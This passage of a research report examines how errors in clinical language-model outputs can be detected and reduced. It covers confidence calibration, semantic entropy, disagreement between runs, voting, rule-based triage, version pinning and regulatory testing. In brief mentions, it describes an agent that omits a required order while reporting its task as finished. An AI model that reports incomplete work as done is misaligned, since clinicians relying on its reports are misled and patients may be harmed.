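where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 answers and 70 of them are right, its ECE is 0.20.

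A well-calibrated model can still fail to show which of its answers are wrong. If a model is right in 74% of cases and states 74% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a clinician cannot tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. Separating wrong answers from right ones requires discrimination, which researchers measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as less certain than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

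### Stated confidence

The easiest warning signal to obtain is a confidence percentage, which a model can be asked to state with its answer. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, asked for this percentage on 94 multiple-choice cases with five options each. They ran every case 20 times at temperature 1.0 so that they could compare two measures, the confidence stated with the first answer and the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

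| Model | First answer right | ECE, stated | ECE, share of runs | AUROC, stated | AUROC, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same as that of a model that always states 95% confidence and is right 74% of the time. Stated confidence worked moderately well for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other two models in the table. With only 94 cases, the differences between stated confidence and repeated runs could be due to chance for those two models, but repeated runs were clearly better for Gemini. Neither signal reliably separated right from wrong answers for GPT-4o, an older model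 that the study also tested.

Han and colleagues then multiplied the two signals. An option that appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average stated confidence of 80% scores 0.6 × 80, or 48. This combined score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, up to 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the confidence stated with a single answer did slightly better and required one run instead of 20.

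A model can also assess its answer in a separate step. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave ten open models 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties, then had each model reread the question and its own answer and rate its certainty. Larger models generally gave more useful ratings, but semantic entropy was the better signal overall.

### Token probability

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a low probability might signal an error without requiring extra runs. The simplest method averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

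These probabilities also reflect the choice of words. A model may put nearly all its probability on a clot in the lung but divide it between "pulmonary embolism", "a clot in the lung" and "PE". Each wording then has a much lower probability than the diagnosis itself. The probability can also be misleadingly high when the model writes its reasoning first. After three paragraphs in favor of pneumonia, "pneumonia" is a very probable next word, even if the first paragraph could easily have favored a clot.

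Testoni and Calixto found that most methods for estimating confidence from a single answer had poor calibration and discrimination. One of them, summing the log probabilities of the chosen tokens, had performed well on nonmedical questions in earlier research but did poorly on clinical ones. Similarly, Shyr and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4's token-level certainty tracked correct diagnoses under only one of their five prompts.

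Hospitals may not have access to these probabilities anyway, since suppliers of commercial models do not always provide them.

### Disagreement between runs

If a model is unsure between two diagnoses, it will often name one in some runs and the other in others. Anyone can check for this without access to the model's internals, though repeating the runs multiplies the cost.

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, asked open-weight models each question ten times and tested whether the spread of answers predicted errors. The AUROC was 0.73 on LongHealth (questions about long patient records) and 0.69 on BioASQ (biomedical research questions). It was only 0.58 on PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) and 0.56 on a task of predicting what happened to emergency department patients after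 their visit.

Agreement among the ten answers helps explain the difference. On LongHealth, it averaged 0.94 when the model was right and 0.77 when it was wrong, which means that many errors were intermittent. On the emergency task, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, so wrong answers were almost as repeatable as right ones.

Disagreement can still be useful if the system is allowed to decline questions. When Eryılmaz and colleagues left out the half of the questions with the most disagreement, accuracy on the rest rose by about 10 percentage points on LongHealth and BioASQ, and by 4 to 5 points on the other two sets. All four gains were larger than those from leaving out a random half. But clinicians may not find a tool worth using if it declines half their questions.

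A flag with this level of discrimination catches some errors and misses many. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and disagreement flags 77 answers. If 20 of the flagged answers are wrong and 57 are right, the flag misses 30 of the 50 errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Right answers | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 77 | 923 | 1,000 |

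Of the 77 flagged answers, 20 (about 26%) are wrong, so reviewing them all is worth a clinician's time. But the other 30 errors go unnoticed, and 3.3% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. The AUROC of this yes-or-no flag is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags (40%) and the share of right answers it leaves unflagged (94%), which is 0.67. The invented flag therefore performs about as well as the ones Eryılmaz and colleagues measured on their two easier tasks.

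As models improve, a larger share of flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the flag worked equally well, it would catch four errors and raise 59 false alarms. Only 6% of the flags would mark real errors, and a busy clinician might reasonably stop reading them.

### Semantic entropy

Disagreements are easy to count when the answers are letters, but free-text answers differ in wording on almost every run, so the software first has to group them by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C,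 and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

The method has four steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

The discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers, is

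DSE = −Σ Pᵢ log₁₀ Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all 15 runs have the same meaning, the result is 0. If all 15 have different meanings, it is log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18.

The method counts two answers as the same only if each implies the other. It therefore separates "pneumonia" from "pneumonia in the left lower lobe", since the second implies the first but not the reverse. This can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and the method counted them as different.

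Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on the probabilities of whole answers. Only one of the five question sets was from the life sciences, and the models are now very old.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the discrete version on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the same model then grouped its own answers. With no filter, GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of the questions. When the researchers kept only questions with an entropy of at most 0.3, it was right on 76.3% of the 334 that remained. GPT-4.1 rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on 499 questions. (The paper's summary gives 63.8%, which does not match its own results for the two sets of images.)

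Much of this gain came from avoiding whole types of questions. One of the two image sets has 125 questions each on scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. GPT-4o was right on 82% of the scan-type questions but only 14% of the abnormality questions. The filter kept 114 scan-type questions and 11 abnormality questions, and accuracy on this set rose from 59% to 79%. Choosing the same number of each type at random would have raised it to about 73%, so a simple rule about which types of questions to answer could have produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

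The filter did badly on questions about abnormalities, where a radiologist would most want help. GPT-4.1's answers passed the filter on 31 of the 125 questions, but only three of those answers were correct. In another case, GPT-4o named the wrong type of scan with an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so no entropy threshold could have caught the error.

The thresholds are also more lenient than they look. If nine of 15 runs produce a diagnosis of a clot and six produce pneumonia, the entropy is 0.29, which is under the stricter limit of 0.3. The study's looser limit of 0.6 allows four different diagnoses, with the runs split four, four, four and three. A hospital that used either limit would give clinicians answers that a large share of the model's runs contradicted.

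### Wrong answers that every run repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with systematic errors. This limitation matters more when a larger share of a model's errors are systematic.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, sorted answers in a way that shows this share directly. They asked each general knowledge question ten times and called a model "sure" if it gave the same choice at least nine times. The table shows the percentage of questions in each category for three models. The last column, calculated from these rounded figures, is the share of wrong answers on which the model was unsure. Disagreement between the repeated answers could have exposed these errors.

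| Model and temperature | Sure, right | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Sure, wrong | Wrong answers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, 0.3 | 41 | 8 | 18 | 33 | 35% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 1.0 | 24 | 25 | 42 | 10 | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.3 | 81 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 1.0 | 77 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 78 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 20% |

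At temperature 1.0, disagreement among repeated answers exposed most of the small model's errors, but only because its answers varied on two-thirds of all questions. The larger models made fewer errors, and most of those were systematic. Raising the temperature exposes more errors, though for Llama 3.3 70B even the highest setting left four out of five undetected.

This seems to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues, who concluded that arbitrary errors were a major part of all errors. The answer format probably explains some of the difference. Their models wrote sentences, so an unsure model could give many different wrong answers, while a multiple-choice question has only three. Both groups tested models that are now outdated, so neither result shows what share of a 2026 model's errors are arbitrary.

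Rewording the question is a stronger check than repeating it, but it can fail in the same way. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked five small models 200 US licensing questions in five styles. The styles included formal clinical language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a practicing physician. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five styles on 77 questions. Its accuracy was between 33.0% and 43.5% on each of the study's three question sets, so it got 113 to 134 of these 200 questions wrong. More than half of its errors would therefore have passed a check that looked for any change in the answer.

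Gemma 2 was the most consistent model in that study and had the lowest accuracy of the models trained to follow instructions. It may have repeated the same medical errors, or it may have been biased toward certain answer letters, since a model biased toward option B will choose it however the question is worded. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the options between runs to guard against this bias.

Larger and newer models also combine high consistency with low accuracy on medical images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hand fractures on X-rays, Mistral Medium 3.1 had the highest agreement between runs (kappa 0.88) but was right only about 38% of the time. GPT-5 Pro was much more accurate but less consistent (kappa 0.71). *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* reports that the most consistent model at reading heart tracings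 was the least accurate, and the most accurate was the least consistent.

The most extreme figures are secondhand. David Talby, chief technology officer of the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, wrote in a MedCity News opinion piece that some models gave the same answer 99% to 100% of the time but were right only about half the time on yes-or-no diagnostic tasks. He attributes this to an unnamed study on the preprint server medRxiv. The result is plausible but may be less alarming than it sounds, because if half the patients in a test have the disease, a model that answers "yes" to every case will be perfectly consistent and 50% accurate. A tester could spot such a model by counting its yes answers.

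A systematic error can also start before the model does any medical reasoning. If an agent opens the wrong patient's chart, every run may summarize that chart accurately and with high confidence. Agreement between the runs would then not show that the summary describes the right patient.

### When a model checks its own work

Some products have a model review its answer before anyone sees it, which works only if the review can catch what the first pass missed. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models applied medical and other concepts the same way when writing and when checking. For example, a model might write an answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge that answer in a separate prompt. The test measures agreement between these two roles, not between repeated runs.

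Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a physician-confirmed collection. After they accounted for exam accuracy, the more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. By their estimate, a model whose consistency score is 0.1 higher has about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The association is based on only ten models and could arise because some models tend to approve whatever they read. Such a model would approve its own answers, and so score as consistent, but might be just as uncritical of a flawed case. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate consistency from this tendency. The association became much weaker when they left out a test of whether a model would accept its own incomplete reasoning. They connect that test to a common failure in triage, where a model gives broadly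 correct advice but leaves out when to seek urgent care.

Within any one model, the score did not predict which concepts the model would get wrong. The score may help a hospital compare products before buying one, but it does not indicate whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model could also warn its user by declining to answer, but models vary widely in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the percentage that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, so a model that never declines scores 100%.

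This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 40 and the second on 5%, the first gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the second gives two wrong answers and declines 38. Both would get the same score on an exam that counts only correct answers, but the second would be much safer in a clinic. The test is not specifically clinical, so the rates on medical questions may differ.

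Ordinary exam scoring encourages guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of nine points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. It can follow this rule only if its confidence is well calibrated, and its stated confidence often is not.

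Models sometimes guess when essential information is missing. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which a researcher named Vohra asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to interpret chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images without attaching any image. In about 82% of nearly 11,700 responses, the models gave no interpretation because there was no image. In the other 18%, or about 2,100 responses, they gave a diagnosis. Ordinary software could prevent this failure by checking for an attachment before calling the model. An omitted allergy or an out-of-date blood test is harder to detect, because the software would first need some indication that the missing fact exists.

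### Whether the reader notices

When no signal warns of an error, the reader has to catch it, and the public does not seem to be good at this. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, found that people who used a chatbot did no better than a control group using more traditional tools. The chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants struggled with the combination. Neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor simulated users predicted these failures.

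This result does not apply directly to clinicians, who know more medicine and should recognize more of the bad advice. But they are least likely to notice an error on questions they would get wrong themselves. In the test by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was usually wrong on eight of the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed. A physician who favored the same wrong answer as the model would have had little reason to object.

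The usual ways of checking an answer are also less reliable than they seem. The reasons a model lists may not be the ones that produced its answer, and a second model may make the same error. When an agent leaves out an order and reports that it has finished, a clinician sees no obviously wrong statement to question.

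## Methods for making clinical outputs more consistent

Developers also try to prevent errors, because readers and warning signals both miss some. Most methods work against only one kind of error. Some remove intermittent errors but leave systematic ones, and one can turn intermittent errors into systematic ones.

### Fixing one answer for each prompt

Deterministic decoding is the most direct way to make a model give the same output each time it receives the same input. It fixes or removes the random choice of tokens and keeps floating-point additions in the same order. This removes variation between runs, but the output can still be wrong.

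System B, the hypothetical triage tool from earlier, has a 10% chance of being wrong about any patient on each run. With a fixed seed, the system makes one random draw for each patient's description and repeats it every time. About 10% of descriptions therefore get a wrong answer on every run, and System B behaves like System A, whose errors are all systematic. Greedy decoding should do better for a one-word answer, because it picks the most probable word and System B's most probable answer is the right one. In a long answer, though, the most probable word at an early step can start a line of reasoning that ends in a less probable conclusion.

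The method also removes a warning sign, because two nurses who enter the same text will get the same answer and see no disagreement. A slightly different wording may still change the advice. The clearest benefit is that, after an incident, investigators can reproduce exactly what the model told the clinician.

### Taking a vote

Majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, uses the random draw instead of removing it. The software sends the same prompt several times, extracts the answer from each run and returns the most common one. With five runs, System B's vote is right if at least three runs are right:

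P(3, 4 or 5 right) = 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five runs are right, and 5 ways to choose which four are right. Voting raises System B's accuracy from 90% to 99.1%. System A stays at 90% because its five runs are either all right or all wrong.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that every patient has the same 90% chance of a right answer, but in practice that chance varies between patients. If the model is right about a difficult patient on only 40% of runs, a majority vote over five runs lowers that to 32%, because most runs give the wrong answer.

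*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting over repeated runs makes a right answer less likely, using two small models and 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single run, a vote over 64 runs lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved a lot on a few questions. Models this weak on a subject are often wrong on most runs, so the harm would be rarer with a stronger model. But a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would not see which patients were worse off.

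On medical questions, voting across repeated runs seems to change results little. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave eight open-weight models 200 radiology questions. The models averaged 79.3% accuracy with greedy decoding and 80.0% with a vote over up to 20 runs. High-risk errors, which a radiologist had judged likely to cause meaningful harm or delay, fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. If each run had independently had a 79.3% chance of success on every question, a 20-run vote would have been right more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors were evidently systematic.

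Wind and colleagues had different models vote in four groups of three, and on average no group beat its best member. On 5.9% of questions, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option. That share rose to 6.5% when the models received retrieved articles, perhaps because all three read the same misleading passage.

At least one hospital system has used voting in practice. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of California San Diego used a model to fill in sepsis quality reports and recorded 3,766 calls to it over three months. The model answered each question about a patient several times, and the software took the majority answer. All runs agreed for 83.6% of patient-question combinations. Average agreement between pairs of runs was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether there was an infection, which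 takes more interpretation. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the reports assess a hospital's care afterwards rather than guiding it.

With free text, the software can take a majority vote on individual facts instead of whole answers. The billing system in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) runs its model several times on a visit note, takes the majority result for each element of the doctor's decision-making, and passes these results to a fixed decision tree that selects the billing code. If two levels tie, the system uses the lower one. A triage system built this way should probably use the more urgent level instead.

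### Leaving the decision to fixed rules

A systematic error needs a correction from outside the model. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation written by a clinician, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. These gains are a best case because the clinician knew the right answer when writing the explanation. Ordinary retrieval from a radiology reference site raised accuracy only to 76.0%.

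For some decisions, experts have already written down what to do. Telephone triage nurses, for example, follow guidelines that list yes-or-no questions in order of urgency, and the first "yes" determines where the patient should go. A program can follow that rule exactly but can't read a nurse's note, so some designs use the language model only to read the note and leave the decision to the program.

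Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built such a system on a commercial set of 314 adult guidelines. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling from the intake note.
2. A search by meaning narrows the guidelines to 50, and the model picks one.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no.
4. The program goes through the answers from most to least urgent and returns the recommendation attached to the first "yes".

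In October 2026, the researchers reported ten runs on each of 50 scenarios, scored on five levels of urgency. They compared the system with the same model in three simpler setups.

| Setup | Average accuracy | Right on all ten runs | Right on some runs | Wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program applies the rule | 96.6% | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Model reads the selected guideline and decides | 91.8% | 43 | 6 | 1 |
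| Model searches the web | 70.6% | 28 | 13 | 9 |
| Model answers alone | 65.8% | 28 | 10 | 12 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline text, which cut the number of scenarios it always got wrong from 12 to one. Taking the decision away from the model eliminated the remaining one and halved the number of scenarios with intermittent errors. Web search slightly reduced the systematic errors but made the answers less stable.

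Taking a majority vote would not reliably fix the remaining three scenarios. The average accuracy implies that the system was right in 13 of their 30 runs, so the vote would be wrong for at least one scenario.

On a larger set of 566 scenarios, the system chose exactly the right recommendation 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the model given the guideline and 47% for the model alone. A panel of five triage nurses scored 94.4% on the smaller set.

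These results come from favorable conditions. The guidelines' own publisher wrote the scenarios, each to test one particular question, and Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. On two outside sets of 43 and 37 cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. In more than half of the errors on the first set, the system made no recommendation because no question got a "yes". Most errors on the second set were wrong recommendations. Clinical experts considered many of these cases too brief to triage without asking the patient for more information, as are many real messages.

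A fixed rule cannot produce a recommendation for a patient the guideline does not cover. Nine of the researchers' own 566 scenarios ended without one. A nurse can at least see this failure and take over. Missing facts are more dangerous, because the system treats anything absent from the note as a "no". For example, if nobody asked a breathless patient whether her calf was swollen, the system would record that it was not. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can answer "unknown" and ask the caller for the missing information.

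The program also depends on the model to extract the facts correctly. Lu, Guo and colleagues (*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, 2026) measured the effect of extraction errors with a system for planning lung cancer treatment. A small model fills in a form from the patient's record, fixed rules work out the cancer's stage and select the relevant part of the guideline, and the model writes up the plan.

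Lu and colleagues gave the rules and the model the same patient facts and the correct stage. The rules selected the same part of the guideline as the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the model with its best prompt. Voting over five runs raised agreement for a different prompt only from 35.4% to 36.1%. In a separate test, the rules had to use a stage based on the model's own reading of the record, and agreement was 67.0%. It fell to 24.7% when the model supplied only a free-text summary and its own estimate of the stage. The rules always gave the same output for the same input, but in this test they applied the guideline to the wrong facts. The models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would presumably extract the facts more accurately.

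### Holding the version still and testing the next one

None of these methods prevents outputs from changing when a supplier updates the model. The usual defense is version pinning, which means requesting one dated version of a model instead of whichever is newest. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends recording the exact version in any validated workflow and reassessing performance after a substantial update.

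Pinning a model version prevents new errors from a new model but preserves the old model's systematic errors, including its outdated advice. For models hosted by OpenAI, pinning is also temporary, because a model that has been shut down no longer accepts ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for several preview versions dated December 2024 and March 2025, 16 to 19 months after those dates. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it as long as it likes.

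Before switching to a new version, a hospital can run regression tests, which use a fixed set of cases to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes rerunning these tests whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or the main documents change. The tests should check requirements rather than wording, for example that an answer contains the right number and that the system still refuses requests outside its scope. For riskier uses, Zhou suggests first running the new version alongside the existing workflow, with staff recording its answers but not acting on them. The paper's example is an assistant for users of clinical research software, not a tool for treating patients.

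In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) add a check on model updates. The hospital, or whoever deploys the model, sets a minimum score for each category of risk and sends an update for review if it falls short in any of them. Separate scores matter because a combined score can hide a decline in one category behind an improvement in another. When the researchers tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, results on database and login code stayed fairly stable, but structured data output often broke.

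That trial, which used 25 programming prompts with three to five runs each, shows how hard it is to set the gate. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but ordinary variation could explain it just as well. If a gate required five right answers out of five on a case, it would stop a model that fails on 10% of runs 41% of the time, but would let through a new version that fails on 30% of runs 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Chishti and colleagues list the number of runs and the choice of thresholds as open problems. Neither they nor Zhou tested their methods in live care.

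### Control questions on a schedule

Regression tests help only if someone knows a change is coming. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to the interface customers used. One fault misrouted up to 16% of requests. Pinning the model version might not have prevented this.

Technicians in medical laboratories regularly run a control sample with a known concentration through each analyzer to catch faults that might otherwise go unnoticed. If the reading falls outside set limits, they hold patients' results until they find the cause. A hospital could check a language model in a similar way by asking it fixed questions every day and comparing the answers with a stored baseline.

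In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, Harada (2026) built a panel of 190 questions about which of two things, such as window glass and steel, would be harder if both were solid blocks. Some of the items compared are ideas that come up in sensitive conversations, such as death, kindness and justice. The answers are used to place every item on a scale from marshmallow (0) to steel (100). A later shift in the position of "death" would prompt a closer look at how the model talks about it.

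ChatGPT 5.4 gave the same answer each time for all 64 repeated pairs. A locally run model did so for 58, and it also ranked a polycarbonate sheet as harder than steel, a result that would have triggered a review. Changing the general framing of the prompt reversed three of 36 answers, so a hospital would have to keep the prompt fixed for its comparisons to be meaningful.

Harada ran the ChatGPT panel in a single session on March 25, 2026, and did not repeat it after an update, so the study does not show that the panel can detect drift. Nobody used the panel in live care. It is unclear whether the hardness of "justice" is related to the advice a patient gets about chest pain. Harada treats a shift only as a reason for further tests.

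Clinical control questions would be easier to interpret. A useful panel probably needs both cases that the model always answers the same way and borderline cases. The stable cases rarely cause false alarms, but their answers may stay the same after an update that changes harder decisions. Borderline cases are more sensitive to such changes, but because their answers vary from run to run, the hospital has to ask each one many times and compare rates.

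### Sending doubtful cases to a clinician

When a check fails, the system can pass the case to a person. The simplest check builds on voting. The system runs five times and gives its answer only if enough runs agree; otherwise, a nurse decides. The table shows what would happen with the two hypothetical systems, as a percentage of all patients.

| Runs that must agree | B: sent to a nurse | B: wrong answers given | A: sent to a nurse | A: wrong answers given |
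|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 0% | 10% |

For System B, requiring four matching runs removes nearly all the errors with a modest amount of work, but requiring five leaves two in five cases to the nurse. System A sends no patients to the nurse under any rule.

Comparing two different models can also miss errors when the models agree. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that two models were relatively reliable when they agreed on self-care for a patient's message, but not when they agreed that a clinician should review it urgently. A clinic that escalated only disagreements would miss errors in the urgent-review group. False alarms also add work. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*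 reports that, in clear recordings of medical speech, about 56% of the words flagged by disagreement between transcription models were real errors.

The workload for clinicians who review a model's answers depends mostly on how often the model is wrong. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a model that sorted the drug treatments of 136 cancer patients into successive lines of therapy. Clinicians corrected the cases they reviewed until no more than 5% of all patients had an error. They had to review 82% of patients when the order was random, 62% when they started with the model's least confident answers, and 46% with the study's own selection method. The 82% figure implies that the model was initially wrong about roughly 28% of patients (5 / 0.18), which explains why clinicians had to review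 almost half the cases even with the best method.

Reviewing every output takes even more work. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, two nurses checked 188 texts that a model had written for bladder cancer patients. Only seven needed no edits, and 59 needed major revision or a complete rewrite. The nurses initially disagreed about how much revision 48 of the texts needed, and a clinician or pathologist had to settle questions about 78 texts. The model, Qwen2-7B, is old and small, so a current one should need fewer corrections.

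Waiting for a person to read the output may be too slow for agents that act on their own. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a design that automatically restricts what an agent may do without approval when a message fails to arrive, an expected acknowledgement is missing or a task stays open too long. Such a check might catch an agent that reports a task as finished when it has not placed a required order, provided the software has a record that the order was due.

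Sometimes asking the patient a question would be more useful than handing the case to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests models on synthetic cases with missing evidence and scores requests for more information separately from handovers. Unnecessary handovers can delay care and add to clinicians' work, but questions that don't affect the decision also take time. The study had no clinically validated standard for when a handover is appropriate, so it could not count any handover as correct.

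## Approving a device whose errors are hard to detect

Each of these safeguards lets some errors through, so a regulator has to decide before a product goes on sale whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most medical devices, regulators base that decision on a defined intended use, an analysis of how the device could cause harm, and tests on inputs like those it will receive in practice. Errors that occur without warning weaken all of this evidence.

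### Where silent failure weakens the case for approval

A product's intended use describes what it does, for which patients, and who uses it. A blood glucose meter can do little besides measure glucose, but a language model will answer almost any question. FDA slides on generative AI list open-ended inputs and outputs as one reason the scope of an intended use is hard to define. A language model can also stay within its intended use on some runs and exceed it on others. The visit summarizer adds a diagnosis on some runs, and a chatbot sold for general information may start telling patients what to do.

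The hazard analysis usually follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a triage tool, the probability could be broken down like this:

probability of harm per use = e × (1 − d) × h

where e is the probability of a serious error, d is the share of serious errors that somebody catches in time, and h is the probability that an uncaught error injures the patient.

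If a device sounds an alarm when it fails, its log helps the maker estimate the error rate, e. When a language model fails silently, the maker hears only about the errors that somebody caught, which occur at a rate of e × d, where d is the fraction caught. A more dangerous tool can therefore generate fewer error reports. Suppose two triage tools each make 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 uses, and clinicians catch 90% of the first tool's errors and 20% of the second's. If they report everything they catch, the first maker receives 900 reports and the second receives 200, but 100 errors reach patients with the first tool and 800 with the second.

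Under ISO 14971, makers should first try to remove a hazard by design, then add protection to the device itself, and only then rely on instructions and training. Telling clinicians to check the output, which makers may offer as a safeguard, belongs to the last and weakest group. Checking also works best on errors that look wrong. A pediatrician will probably question an adult dose for an infant, but advice to book a routine appointment looks ordinary even when the patient has a clot in the lung. A maker who measures d by planting obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate it.

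Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This change would give makers less reason to rely on others to catch errors that look plausible, but it would not make those errors easier to detect.

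If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to judge the risk. This favors designs that limit the harm a single wrong output can cause.

Generative devices can also be hard to test. A maker normally tests a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as saying that the range of both for these devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A sample can still give a useful estimate of how often a device fails on patients like those in the sample, but it provides little information about patients and phrasings that were left out.

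### How many cases a test needs

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 3,000 cases finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A product used 100,000 times a year could therefore make about 100 serious errors a year and still be consistent with the test. A single serious error among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the test would need roughly 4,750 cases in total, with no further serious errors, to bring it back to 0.1%.

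The cases have to be independent, and repeated runs of one case are not. The usual correction divides the total number of runs by the design effect:

equivalent independent cases = M × N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where M is the number of cases, N is the number of runs per case, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. The correlation is 1 if all errors are systematic and 0 if they strike at random. Ten runs on each of 300 cases also make 3,000 answers, but with a correlation of 0.8 they carry the information of 3,000 / 8.2, or about 366 cases.

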